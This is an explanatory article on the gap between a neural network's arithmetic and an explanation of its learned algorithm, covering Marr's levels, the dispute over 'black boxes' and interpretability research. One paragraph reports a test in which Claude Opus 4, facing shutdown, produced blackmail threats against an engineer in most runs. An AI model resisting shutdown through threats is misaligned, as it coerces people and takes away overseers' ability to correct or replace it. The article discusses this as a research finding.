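# The gap between a neural network's arithmetic and an explanation of what it has learned

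## What a trained network computes, and the levels at which it can be described

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers through long chains of simple arithmetic. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. They take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. People write the program that does the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers that determine the output, adjusting them over a very large number of examples. Researchers can write down everything a network does as arithmetic, but they disagree about how far such a record explains what the network has learned.

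### The arithmetic of a forward pass

A very small network is enough to introduce the terms. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line Python program that trains a tiny language model on 32,000 first names and then uses it to invent new ones. The model's tokens are the 26 letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start or end of a name. Its design follows GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with a few simplifications.

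The numbers in a network are stored in arrays called tensors. A tensor can be a single list (a vector), a table with rows and columns (a matrix), or a stack of such tables. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed while people use the network. Microgpt has 4,192 of them. An activation is a number that the network computes for a particular input, so activations change from one text to the next.

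Matrix multiplication combines parameters and activations. When a matrix multiplies a vector, each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, with the weights taken from the corresponding row of the matrix. If the rows are (2, −1) and (0, 3) and the vector is (4, 5), the result is (3, 15), because 2·4 − 1·5 = 3 and 0·4 + 3·5 = 15.

A neuron is a hidden unit of the network that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. In microgpt the function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Microgpt has 64 neurons, each with 16 weights, and another matrix turns their 64 activations back into 16 numbers.

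A forward pass is one run of this arithmetic from input to output. Microgpt looks up 16 numbers for the current letter and 16 for its position in the name, and adds the two lists. The result goes through a step called attention and then through the 64 neurons, and each stage adds its output to its input. A final matrix produces 27 scores, one for each token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

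Attention is the only part of the network that lets the calculation at one token use activations from earlier tokens. It calculates how much each earlier token contributes by multiplying activations together, so the proportions differ from text to text.

### Why "only tensor products" is not quite accurate

People sometimes sum up a neural network as "only tensor products", meaning that it does nothing except multiply and add arrays of numbers. The phrase leaves out functions such as ReLU and softmax, and layers of neurons would gain nothing from being stacked without them. Suppose that one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by a matrix W₂. The rules of matrix multiplication give

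W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

The product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, which can be computed in advance. Any further linear layers combine with it in the same way, so a stack of any depth can do no more than one matrix.

If a network's first layer turns a number x into the pair (x, −x) and its second layer adds the two, the output is always zero. With ReLU between the layers, the output becomes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x, so inputs of 5 and −5 both give 5. No matrix can do this alone, because reversing the sign of a matrix's input always reverses the sign of its output. Mathematicians call functions such as ReLU nonlinear for this reason.

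### How many operations one token takes

In a forward pass, each parameter in a matrix is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore estimates the bulk of the computation at 2N operations per token for a network with N parameters. *CWM* (2025) and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) use the same estimate. In microgpt, 688 parameters are in lookup tables and need no multiplication, and the other 3,504 account for roughly 7,000 operations per letter.

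Full-sized models differ from small ones mainly in their number of parameters and operations. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 32.8 billion parameters for its openly available model Qwen3-32B, so the model needs about 65 billion operations to process one token. A person doing one operation per second without a break would need about 2,000 years for that token.

Attention adds a smaller number of operations per token, which depends on the length of the text. It is about 2 × layers × tokens × width, where width is the number of activations the network carries for each token. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* lists 64 layers and a width of 5,120. For a text of 4,096 tokens, attention therefore adds about 2.7 billion operations per token, or about 4% of the main computation. This share rises with the length of the text. To limit it, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in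 *Olmo 3*, restrict attention in three of every four layers to a window of 4,096 tokens.

The low-level description of a network consists of its list of operations and its parameters. Together they determine every number in a forward pass, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

### Training code, parameters and the learned algorithm

A claim to know how a network works may be about the code that trained it, the parameters training produced, or the procedure those parameters carry out. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these a writer means.

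People write the training code, and its core is short. Karpathy says the 200 lines of microgpt contain all the algorithms needed, and that everything else in larger systems is for efficiency. Training starts with all 4,192 parameters set to small random numbers. At each step, the code runs the network on one name and measures how badly it predicted each next letter. This score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct letter, averaged over the name. The code then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and uses the results to adjust every parameter slightly. After 1,000 steps, the loss has dropped from about 3.3, the value for an even guess among 27 tokens, to about 2.37, which corresponds to an even guess among roughly 11. The network now produces names such as "karai" and "lenne".

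Training produces a network's parameters, which anyone who has the files can read. The parameters of Qwen3-32B fill 17 files that Qwen offers for download, totaling 65.5 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. The files contain every parameter, labeled by layer and matrix, but have no labels for what each one contributes to an answer.

The learned algorithm is the procedure by which the trained network gets from input to output, stated in terms of what the numbers stand for. Nobody wrote this procedure, and no line of microgpt mentions vowels or common endings, though the trained network may well use both. Karpathy illustrates attention with the name "emma", and suggests that at the second "m" the network might have learned to search for recent vowels. This is an example of what attention allows, and finding out whether a particular trained copy does this requires examining its parameters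 and activations.

This gap exists even without commercial secrecy. Many leading developers keep their parameters and training data private, which leaves outsiders little to study besides a model's behavior. For Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues released the training data, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. An outsider can follow the 32-billion-parameter model from its first stage, on 5.5 trillion tokens, through about 56 days of work on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. But the release includes no written account of the algorithm the model learned, because Ettinger and colleagues did not have one.

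### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr provided a widely used vocabulary for such distinctions in his book *Vision* (1982). Marr thought that one can almost never understand a complex system simply by extrapolating from the properties of its smallest parts. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature, pressure and density, without writing an equation for each particle, and then try to show that this description agrees in principle with a description of the particles. Marr distinguished three levels of description for machines that process information, and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

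The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds up prices. It adds them, and does not multiply them, because of what shoppers expect from a bill:

- buying nothing costs nothing
- the order of the goods makes no difference
- paying for the goods in two piles gives the same total
- returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

Marr took these rules to define addition. Other operations also satisfy all four, such as cubing the prices, adding the cubes and taking the cube root of the sum, but multiplication does not.

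An algorithmic description explains how the machine adds. It must specify a representation, which is a way of writing the numbers, and a procedure that works on it. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice matters because powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward. With decimal digits, the usual procedure starts on the right and carries. For 37 + 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, for a total of 62. A binary machine would reach the same total by different steps.

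The implementation level concerns the machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr described the three levels as only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each. Someone can know that a device performs addition without knowing which procedure it follows, or know the procedure without knowing what the device is made of. Marr held that understanding a device completely requires understanding it at all three levels.

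Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. They place the training objective, predicting the next token, at the computational level, the representations and processes by which the model approaches that objective at the algorithmic level, and the weights and units at the implementation level. The chips that run the arithmetic are below these, and real computers have many more than three layers. The important difference from the cash register is at the algorithmic level, since engineers chose the register's procedure before they built it, whereas a language model's procedure comes out of training.

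An explanation at one level can be useful even when questions at other levels remain open. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. They say the likely reason is that the number 30 is more common in ordinary text, and a system trained to predict text does better when the right answer is probable. This explains the pattern of errors from the training objective alone, but not the steps GPT-4 uses to count.

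Some neuroscientists doubt that the levels separate so cleanly outside ordinary computers. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, accepts the separation for digital machines, where students learn the problem of sorting a list first and then several algorithms for it. In a brain, Pillow argues, the connections may themselves be the computation, and one could assign a neural network used as a model of the brain to any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the question. Pillow is writing about neuroscience, but the same doubt applies to trained networks in general. A researcher following Marr's scheme would look for a middle level in a trained network, but training may not have produced a clearly defined one.

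### The dispute

There are three competing views of what remains to be explained. The first is that people already understand neural networks. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue this in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* because people designed and built the mechanism, know what it is for, and know which mathematical function they want it to approximate. The second view is that the arithmetic leaves out the learned algorithm. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers can in theory read out every parameter and measure the activations, yet the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover learned algorithms from these parameters and activations. The third view is that a trained network may have no short explanation. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*,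 predicts that for some advanced systems the only correct explanation will be the entire system.

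## The view that neural networks are already understood

In a May 2026 preprint, Guest and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands object to calling neural networks black boxes, meaning devices whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot. Executives, reporters and many scientists use the term, but Guest and colleagues consider it inappropriate at best, and malicious at worst, for a device that people built.

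They call the mistake mysterianism, the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They argue that, whatever its merits for the mind, this idea does not apply to a device when engineers know its mechanism, its purpose and the function it is meant to approximate. In microgpt's case, the code lists every operation, the purpose is to invent names, and the function maps the letters so far to the next letter.

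Guest and colleagues also explain why, in their view, so many people wrongly believe that neural networks are not understood. They say that "understanding" has no technical definition in these debates, so people can use the word to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

The claim that people designed and built these systems is true of the code. It is less clearly true of the parameters, because an automatic procedure set them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI and has a stake in the question, compares them with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every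 number in the program meant, because they had put each one there for a reason. Guest and colleagues need a reason to think that the missing explanation of the parameters does not matter, and three of their arguments bear on this.

### Understanding one unit and understanding many

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the total z through the logistic function σ:

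p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. A neuron also computes a total and applies a function to it, although many networks now use ReLU or a similar function instead of σ. *Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Amsterdam, starts with one logistic regression unit, then introduces several units working in parallel on the same inputs, and then adds further layers.

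Statisticians understand logistic regression, and a neural network consists of many units that do basically the same arithmetic. Guest and colleagues ask, if we understand one unit, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?" They suggest that there is none, and that understanding a network through its units is exactly what mechanistic understanding means. Many researchers agree with them about the single unit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), for example, finds nothing surprising or mysterious in a neuron, whether biological or artificial.

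The step from one unit to many is harder to defend, because understanding a logistic regression means being able to say what each weight does separately. Raising x₁ by one multiplies the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), by e^(w₁), whatever the values of the other inputs. If w₁ is 0.7, for example, the odds roughly double.

Stacked units do not have this property. Suppose that a network has to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0, a rule that logicians call "exclusive or". A single unit answers yes when z is above zero, so it would need weights that satisfy all four of these conditions:

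- b < 0 (neither input is 1, so the answer is no)
- w₁ + b > 0 (only the first input is 1)
- w₂ + b > 0 (only the second input is 1)
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 (both inputs are 1, so the answer is no).

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions.

Three units are enough:

h₁ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)

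h₂ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)

output = σ(20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10).

Here h₁ is close to 1 when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is close to 1 only when both are. The output is close to 1 when h₁ is close to 1 and h₂ is close to 0. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₂ is 0 and lowers it if x₂ is 1, so nobody can say what x₁ contributes without looking at the rest of the network.

The same three units can also implement the rule with h₁ = σ(20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10), h₂ = σ(20x₂ − 20x₁ − 10) and output = σ(20h₁ + 20h₂ − 10). Here h₁ detects the first input without the second, h₂ detects the second without the first, and the output unit turns on when either of them is on. Someone who knows how a unit works, what the network is for and which function it computes still has to read the weights to find out which of the two procedures it uses.

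Guest and colleagues could fairly answer that reading the weights of these three units takes a minute and reveals no new kind of thing. Doing the same for billions of parameters is a field of research. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, who say they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it produces the behavior they see.

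### What networks could compute and what training finds

Guest and colleagues also make the stronger claim that networks are "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. Two mathematical results seem to contradict this.

The first is universal approximation. A network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, as closely as desired, if it has enough neurons. For a single input x, a logistic unit σ(k(x − a)) with large k switches sharply from 0 to 1 at the point a. Subtracting a second unit that switches at a later point b leaves a block that is close to 1 between a and b and close to 0 elsewhere. The output layer can give the block any height. A row of 100 narrow blocks, made from 200 neurons, approximates a curve in 100 steps, and more blocks approximate it more closely.

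The second result concerns Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any procedure that any computer can, given enough time and memory. One forward pass of a language model goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence. But a chatbot runs in a loop, adding each new token to the text and then processing the longer text, so it can write down intermediate results and use them later. Mathematicians have proved that suitable networks run in this way are Turing complete. A laptop is Turing complete in the same qualified sense, since its memory is also finite.

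So "only correlations" cannot be a limit on what a neural network can compute. A large enough network could run a chess program, which a logistic regression could not do.

Neither result is about training, though. The approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradual adjustment from random starting values will reach them, and the network may need to be impossibly large. Cutting the range of each of ten inputs into 100 steps produces 100¹⁰ blocks, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The block construction also does not refute the claim that networks merely store things, because a row of blocks is a lookup table. A network built this way would match the function well without containing anything that most people would call a method.

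The two theorems therefore leave open a wide range of possibilities, from memorized tables to general procedures. Evidence about where a given network falls in that range has to come from the network itself, and its behavior provides some. A chess game between good players soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, so a network that plays such positions well is doing more than recalling stored games. It could still be using many other methods, some of which a critic might call statistical.

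### Unpredictable systems

Another common reason for saying that nobody understands neural networks is that they surprise their makers. Guest and colleagues reply that every computational system, from pendulums to databases, behaves in ways that people cannot predict or control, and that experts understand such systems anyway.

People who hold this view use the example of the double pendulum, a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. Its equations of motion follow from Newton's laws and fit on a page. Its motion is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting position grows exponentially. If an error doubled every half second, it would be about a million times larger after ten seconds. Nobody can measure the starting position well enough to predict the motion for long, but physicists still consider the double pendulum understood.

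This is a good argument against treating surprise as proof of ignorance. The comparison even understates the case, since a network's parameters are available exactly and anyone who has them can find out what the network will do by running it. People usually have no way to know the result without running it.

But there are also systems whose parts people understood long before they understood the whole, and gases are the best-known case. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and they apply to a gas molecule (treated as a tiny ball) as much as to a pendulum. Take one molecule of mass m moving back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits the same wall every 2L/v seconds and transfers momentum 2mv each time, so its average push on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules that move in all three directions in a box of volume V gives the pressure:

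P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / 3V,

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The formula contains no physics beyond Newton's. All the same, physicists took until the second half of the 19th century to develop results like it into statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave, and they regard that theory as an advance in understanding.

The Mandelbrot set is a similar case from pure mathematics. It comes from repeating one short rule, "square the number and add c", starting from zero. When c is 1, the results grow without limit: 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on. When c is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0 forever. The set contains every c, including complex numbers, for which the results stay within bounds. Its boundary is endlessly intricate, which few people would have guessed from the rule.

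Knowing the parts can therefore leave a great deal to discover. But the comparison with gases may not hold for networks. The pressure formula works because the molecules of a gas are interchangeable and their differences disappear in the average. Training gives each parameter its own value, and those differences separate a network that writes poems from one that outputs noise. Averaging over them would remove what people want explained. The history of physics makes it reasonable to look for a higher-level theory of a trained network, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

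### Stored data

Guest and colleagues do accept that we don't understand "the data compressed or stored" inside a network. They compare a network to a database and say that both hold only data. A library might scan its paper documents and add a search language so that readers can find every document containing a certain word. A historian who uses the library has little interest in the paper or the search language, and wants to understand the content of the documents, which comes from the world.

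The comparison is strong because much of what a language model can do depends on what its training text contained. Its weak point is the word "compressed", because text can be compressed in many ways. The larger Olmo 3 model saw about 170 tokens per parameter in the first stage of training alone. The parameters cannot hold all that text word for word, so training must have reduced it to something smaller.

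A file that lists every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. A system could store the whole file as a table, or it could store only the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying, then work out each entry when someone needs it. Both methods reproduce the file perfectly, but only the second can give the answer to 1,004 + 7, which is missing from the table. Someone who wants to know how far to trust the system needs to know which method it uses, and they can't learn that by studying the file.

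Compression that loses information works the same way. A chess program might reduce each position to the total value of the pieces, counting 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. It then can't distinguish two positions that have the same pieces on different squares, so it will make mistakes wherever the arrangement matters. A program that kept different information from the same games would make different mistakes.

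Programmers designed the library's search language and wrote a manual for it, so it does not need investigating, but no one designed the way a network gets from a question to its stored material.

The claim that people know which function a network is meant to approximate holds only for the training examples. Suppose the examples for the two-input network above leave out one of the four cases, the one where both inputs are 1. "Exactly one" and "at least one" then fit the examples equally well. The network's output in the missing case depends on what training produced, and the examples contain no right answer to compare it with. Most of what people type into a chatbot is likewise missing from its training examples.

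Guest and colleagues might say that the form in which a network stores its data is part of the data. The two sides would then agree that something is unknown and disagree about what to call it. The claim that networks contain only data goes further, because it implies that researchers who look inside will find stored associations and no general procedures. That is an empirical prediction that could be right for some tasks and wrong for others.

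### Related arguments about black boxes

The complaint about mysterianism dates back to at least 2016. In a machine learning workshop talk that year, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni used the same word for the common statement that researchers understand little about what networks learn. Yarkoni found the statement surprising, because the people who made it plainly knew an enormous amount about their systems, and troubling, because anyone who believed it had little reason to expect progress. Yarkoni advised researchers to put aside most questions about what information a network contains and to study architecture and algorithms. Guest and colleagues, by contrast, think the contents are the part still worth understanding.

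A 2023 essay in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, stated that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill's response on the magazine's blog, *Bigger than a Blackbox*, asked what such an understanding would be. People are puzzled when the units of a network that recognizes dogs in pictures do not seem to correspond to a wet nose, ears or fur. Hill sees no reason why they should. People may not know which features they use themselves, and might recognize a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head. Physicians once explained personality by blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile, and nobody now would expect a network to have units for those. On this account, a network is a "white box", fully open to view, and it looks mysterious only when people try to force its contents into familiar concepts.

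Hill's argument is a useful warning against assuming that a network uses the same categories as people. It does not rule out that the network uses other categories that people could learn to describe, just as doctors eventually replaced the four humors with better categories.

Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* (2025) is more concerned with what companies choose to keep private. It distinguishes interpretability, which is about the internal mathematics, from transparency, which is about decisions that people made and could disclose, such as which data to train on, how to judge that data, and what to put in the system prompt (the instructions a company places ahead of the user's text). When Elon Musk's company released its chatbot Grok, for example, its system prompt included the instruction to "provide truthful and based insights". Anyone who reads that line learns something about why Grok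 sounds different from its competitors, without studying its neurons. Salvaggio recalls that early critics of black boxes worried about banks using software for loan decisions, and wanted to see the data and the decision process.

Salvaggio also thinks mystery is good for business, because a product its makers cannot control looks shoddy unless it inspires awe. *When the black box problem becomes the default message* reports a similar charge that companies blur the distinction between what nobody could ever know and what they could find out with enough money and attention.

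In one of Salvaggio's examples, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by giving it emails in which an engineer planned to shut it down, along with hints that the engineer was having an affair. The model produced blackmail threats in 84% of cases, and some news reports linked this to the model being a black box. Salvaggio answers that the testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and that it generated text to suit the scenario. This reasonably explains why blackmail came up at all, but not what was different inside the network in the other 16% of cases.

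Salvaggio accepts that this kind of question is open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Salvaggio thinks this is accurate about the connections between neurons, but objects to using the same words to suggest that a higher intelligence is emerging. The philosopher Chirimuuta takes a similar middle position. She argues that it would be wrong to call networks literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about the internal structure, but that the exact route by which a network reaches an answer is often opaque to them.

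### The claim that research had "resolved" the problem

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President and the UK Parliament that the logic behind AI models' conclusions had been a black box, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim on its behalf to a US Senate forum on December 6, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023). The firm was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, and it did not name the advances in either version.

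Guest and colleagues hold that how networks work was never a mystery, whereas Andreessen Horowitz held that it had been one until the industry resolved it. The firm's claim was about research results, so researchers could check it, and they rejected it. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, as saying that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the claim was false. In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, called it "quite accurate" to say that people do not understand how neural networks work.

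Some of the claim's backers abandoned it. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to the President, said that he had not proofread it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. Casado conceded, when pressed, that the claim was untrue.

Researchers then argued about where the idea had come from. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) partly blamed Anthropic for overselling its interpretability results. Commenters replied that Anthropic had always said much remained to be done, and that only the firm that made the claim was at fault. Casper agreed that this was basically fair, but still thought that broad headlines about interpretable features in large models had contributed to the misunderstanding.

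Later work did not support the firm's claim. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in January 2025, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions described problems the field had yet to solve. In an interview with Rob Wiblin that July, Nanda said he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models and had come to see interpretability as one useful tool among several.

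### What this view gets right

People who say neural networks are already understood are right about how the networks are built. Gyges thinks people do not understand these systems in most of the ways that matter. But he agrees that engineers fully understand the mathematics, the training procedure and the training objective, because otherwise they could not build the systems.

This knowledge also explains some behavior. For example, Ku and colleagues traced GPT-4's errors in counting letters to the training objective without examining the network's internals.

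Guest and colleagues are also right that "we do not understand it" is a poor premise for conclusions about minds. Failing to understand two things is not evidence that they are connected, yet some people argue that networks may be conscious because nobody knows how either networks or consciousness works.

People who hold this view use "understand" in the sense that a mechanic understands gasoline engines. The mechanic knows what that kind of machine is made of, what it is for and why the design can work. In Marr's terms, this covers the computational and implementation levels. Gyges accepts that a network is "just statistics", but compares this to knowing that rivers are just water, which reveals almost nothing about any particular river. Researchers who say they do not understand a network usually mean that they do not know the algorithm one particular trained copy has learned, which general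 knowledge of the design does not include.

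## The view that the arithmetic leaves out the learned algorithm

People who hold this view accept that a network's arithmetic determines everything the network does. They argue that describing the arithmetic still doesn't explain the network, because an explanation has to do more than reproduce the output.

### The trace of a computation

Anyone who has a neural network's parameters can produce one kind of explanation, a trace, which lists every operation the network carried out on a particular input and the result of each. Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that when a network f turns an input x into an output y, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, and anyone can check each line.

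Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless consider traces poor explanations, because they are usually neither concise nor illuminating. A trace of one token in Qwen3-32B would contain about 65 billion operations. A trace also covers only a single input, so someone who had checked every line for one prompt would still know very little about what the network does with another.

The problem also exists in networks small enough to print. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, described in *AlgZoo*. A person could trace the smaller ones by hand. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand some of the networks, but in January 2026 they wrote that the field was not close to fully understanding the collection.

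Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask a better explanation to compress what it explains. It should state regularities from which a person can work out many outputs, including outputs that nobody has seen yet. Compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand. They also set four conditions for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- it is about the network itself, and not the software around it
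- it refers to things that really exist in the network
- it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps
- it makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

The third condition rules out some true explanations. For example, explaining that a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do cites a law but leaves out the mechanism. A mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them and makes the rod longer.

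For the same reason, an explanation of a network has to match more than the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "behaviorally faithful" if it gives the same outputs as the network, and "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps also match the activations at each layer.

### Two networks for one rule

Two very small networks show what an algorithmic description adds. Each has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

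A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

A and B both compute exclusive-or when the inputs are 0 or 1. On (1, 1), A gives ReLU(2) − 2·ReLU(1) = 2 − 2 = 0, and B gives ReLU(0) + ReLU(0) = 0. They also agree on the other three input pairs, so the four outputs are not enough to tell them apart.

The two networks use different procedures, each of which can be described in a sentence. Network A adds its inputs and measures how close the total is to 1, so its output rises from 0 to 1 as the total does, then falls by 1 for each further unit the total increases. Network B measures how far apart its inputs are.

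With these descriptions, a reader can predict the outputs for new inputs without working through the formulas again. On (0.5, 0.5) the total is exactly 1, so A gives 1, but the inputs are equal, so B gives 0. On (2, 0) the total is one unit past 1, so A gives 0, but the inputs are 2 apart, so B gives 2. The descriptions also cover infinitely many inputs, which no collection of traces can do. For example, adding 10 to both inputs never changes B's output, and moving an amount from one input to the other never changes A's.

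The same descriptions predict the effects of changing the network. If an engineer deletes A's second neuron, the output keeps rising after the total passes 1, so A gives 2 on (1, 1) but remains correct on the other three pairs. Without its second neuron, B can detect only that the first input is larger, so it fails on (0, 1).

They can also identify the cause of an error. Suppose a factory uses A to detect disagreement between two sensors, each of which reports a number from 0 to 1. When both sensors read 0.5, A signals complete disagreement. An engineer who checks the trace will find every addition correct. The factory should have used B, because A uses only the total of the two readings, and 0.5 + 0.5 equals 1 + 0.

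All of this follows from the formulas. Anyone who knows some algebra can see that B is the absolute value of x₁ − x₂, and Guest and colleagues could say that this is just more arithmetic. But someone has to do the algebra, and for a large network nobody knows in advance which simplifications will work.

### The cost of a proof with and without the algorithm

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much work knowing the algorithm can save. They trained 151 small networks, each with one attention step and no layer of neurons, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.9% of all possible lists.

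The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which amounts to a trace for every input. There are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, and the proof takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (141 trillion). Gross and colleagues limited the lists to four numbers because this proof would have taken too much computation for longer ones.

Gross and colleagues then examined the parameters to find out how the networks do the task. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and the network copies the numbers that receive the most weight. The order of the list makes almost no difference. Using part of this knowledge, they proved that the networks are right at least 95.3% of the time on average. The proof took about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), roughly four million times fewer than checking every list.

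Proofs that relied on more of the interpretation were shorter still, at about 2²¹ operations, but one of the better ones guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%. The description "attend to the largest number and copy it" leaves out small irregularities in the parameters, and a proof that doesn't examine them has to assume they lower accuracy as much as possible. The description is a good approximation of what the networks do, but the gap between 70% and 99.9% gives an idea of how much it leaves unproved.

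### A chess program's search depth

An algorithmic description can also help someone who cannot follow the arithmetic. For example, a person trying to beat a hand-coded chess program in a fair game gets little help from knowing what the program is for (Marr's computational level) and having full access to the computer it runs on (his implementation level).

Knowing that the program looks only three moves ahead would help the person much more. They could then prepare a threat that takes four moves to carry out, which the program would detect too late. If the program relied on memorized positions instead, a better plan would be to play unusual moves early to reach a position it had not stored.

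The person could find out the search depth without reading any code, by setting up threats of different lengths and seeing which ones the program misses. Search depth is a fact about the algorithm, even when someone learns it from experiments on behavior. Such experiments may be less practical for a network, because the people who train it to play chess do not decide whether it memorizes or calculates, or how far ahead it calculates. A tester therefore has to guess what kind of weakness to look for.

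### The redescription fallacy

The difference between a network's arithmetic and its algorithm also limits what people can conclude from the arithmetic. People often argue that a language model cannot reason because it only does linear algebra or only predicts the next token. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the redescription fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because its operations also have a simpler, less impressive description. They point out that a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings but can still produce harmony. The same reasoning would imply that people cannot think, because brain activity is neurons firing.

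It is sometimes valid to argue that a system lacks an ability because it fits a simpler description. Millière and Buckner accept such an argument if there is evidence that no system fitting that description could have the ability. For example, a stack of linear layers cannot compute an absolute value, and a single logistic regression unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Both limits can be proved briefly from the arithmetic, but people who call a language model "only linear algebra" don't offer a proof that it lacks an ability.

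Pointing out the fallacy shows that "it cannot do X" does not follow from "it is linear algebra", but it does not show that the network does X. Microgpt performs the same kinds of operations before training as after it, but before training its parameters are random and it cannot produce plausible names. Anyone who claims or denies that a language model reasons needs evidence about that model.

Good performance is not always enough to show that a system is intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a suitable reply to anything a questioner might say. The machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, would converse like a person by looking up its answers, and most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner believe that language models do more than look up answers, but they recommend starting from the assumption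 that a model is a Blockhead and asking whether the evidence, including evidence about what happens inside the model, refutes it.

The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* says that someone could in principle describe a whole language model as one giant mathematical function, but that this description alone would be "useless" for explaining what the model does in a specific context. It would not identify which parts of the model cause which behavior.

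### Weak and explanatory understanding

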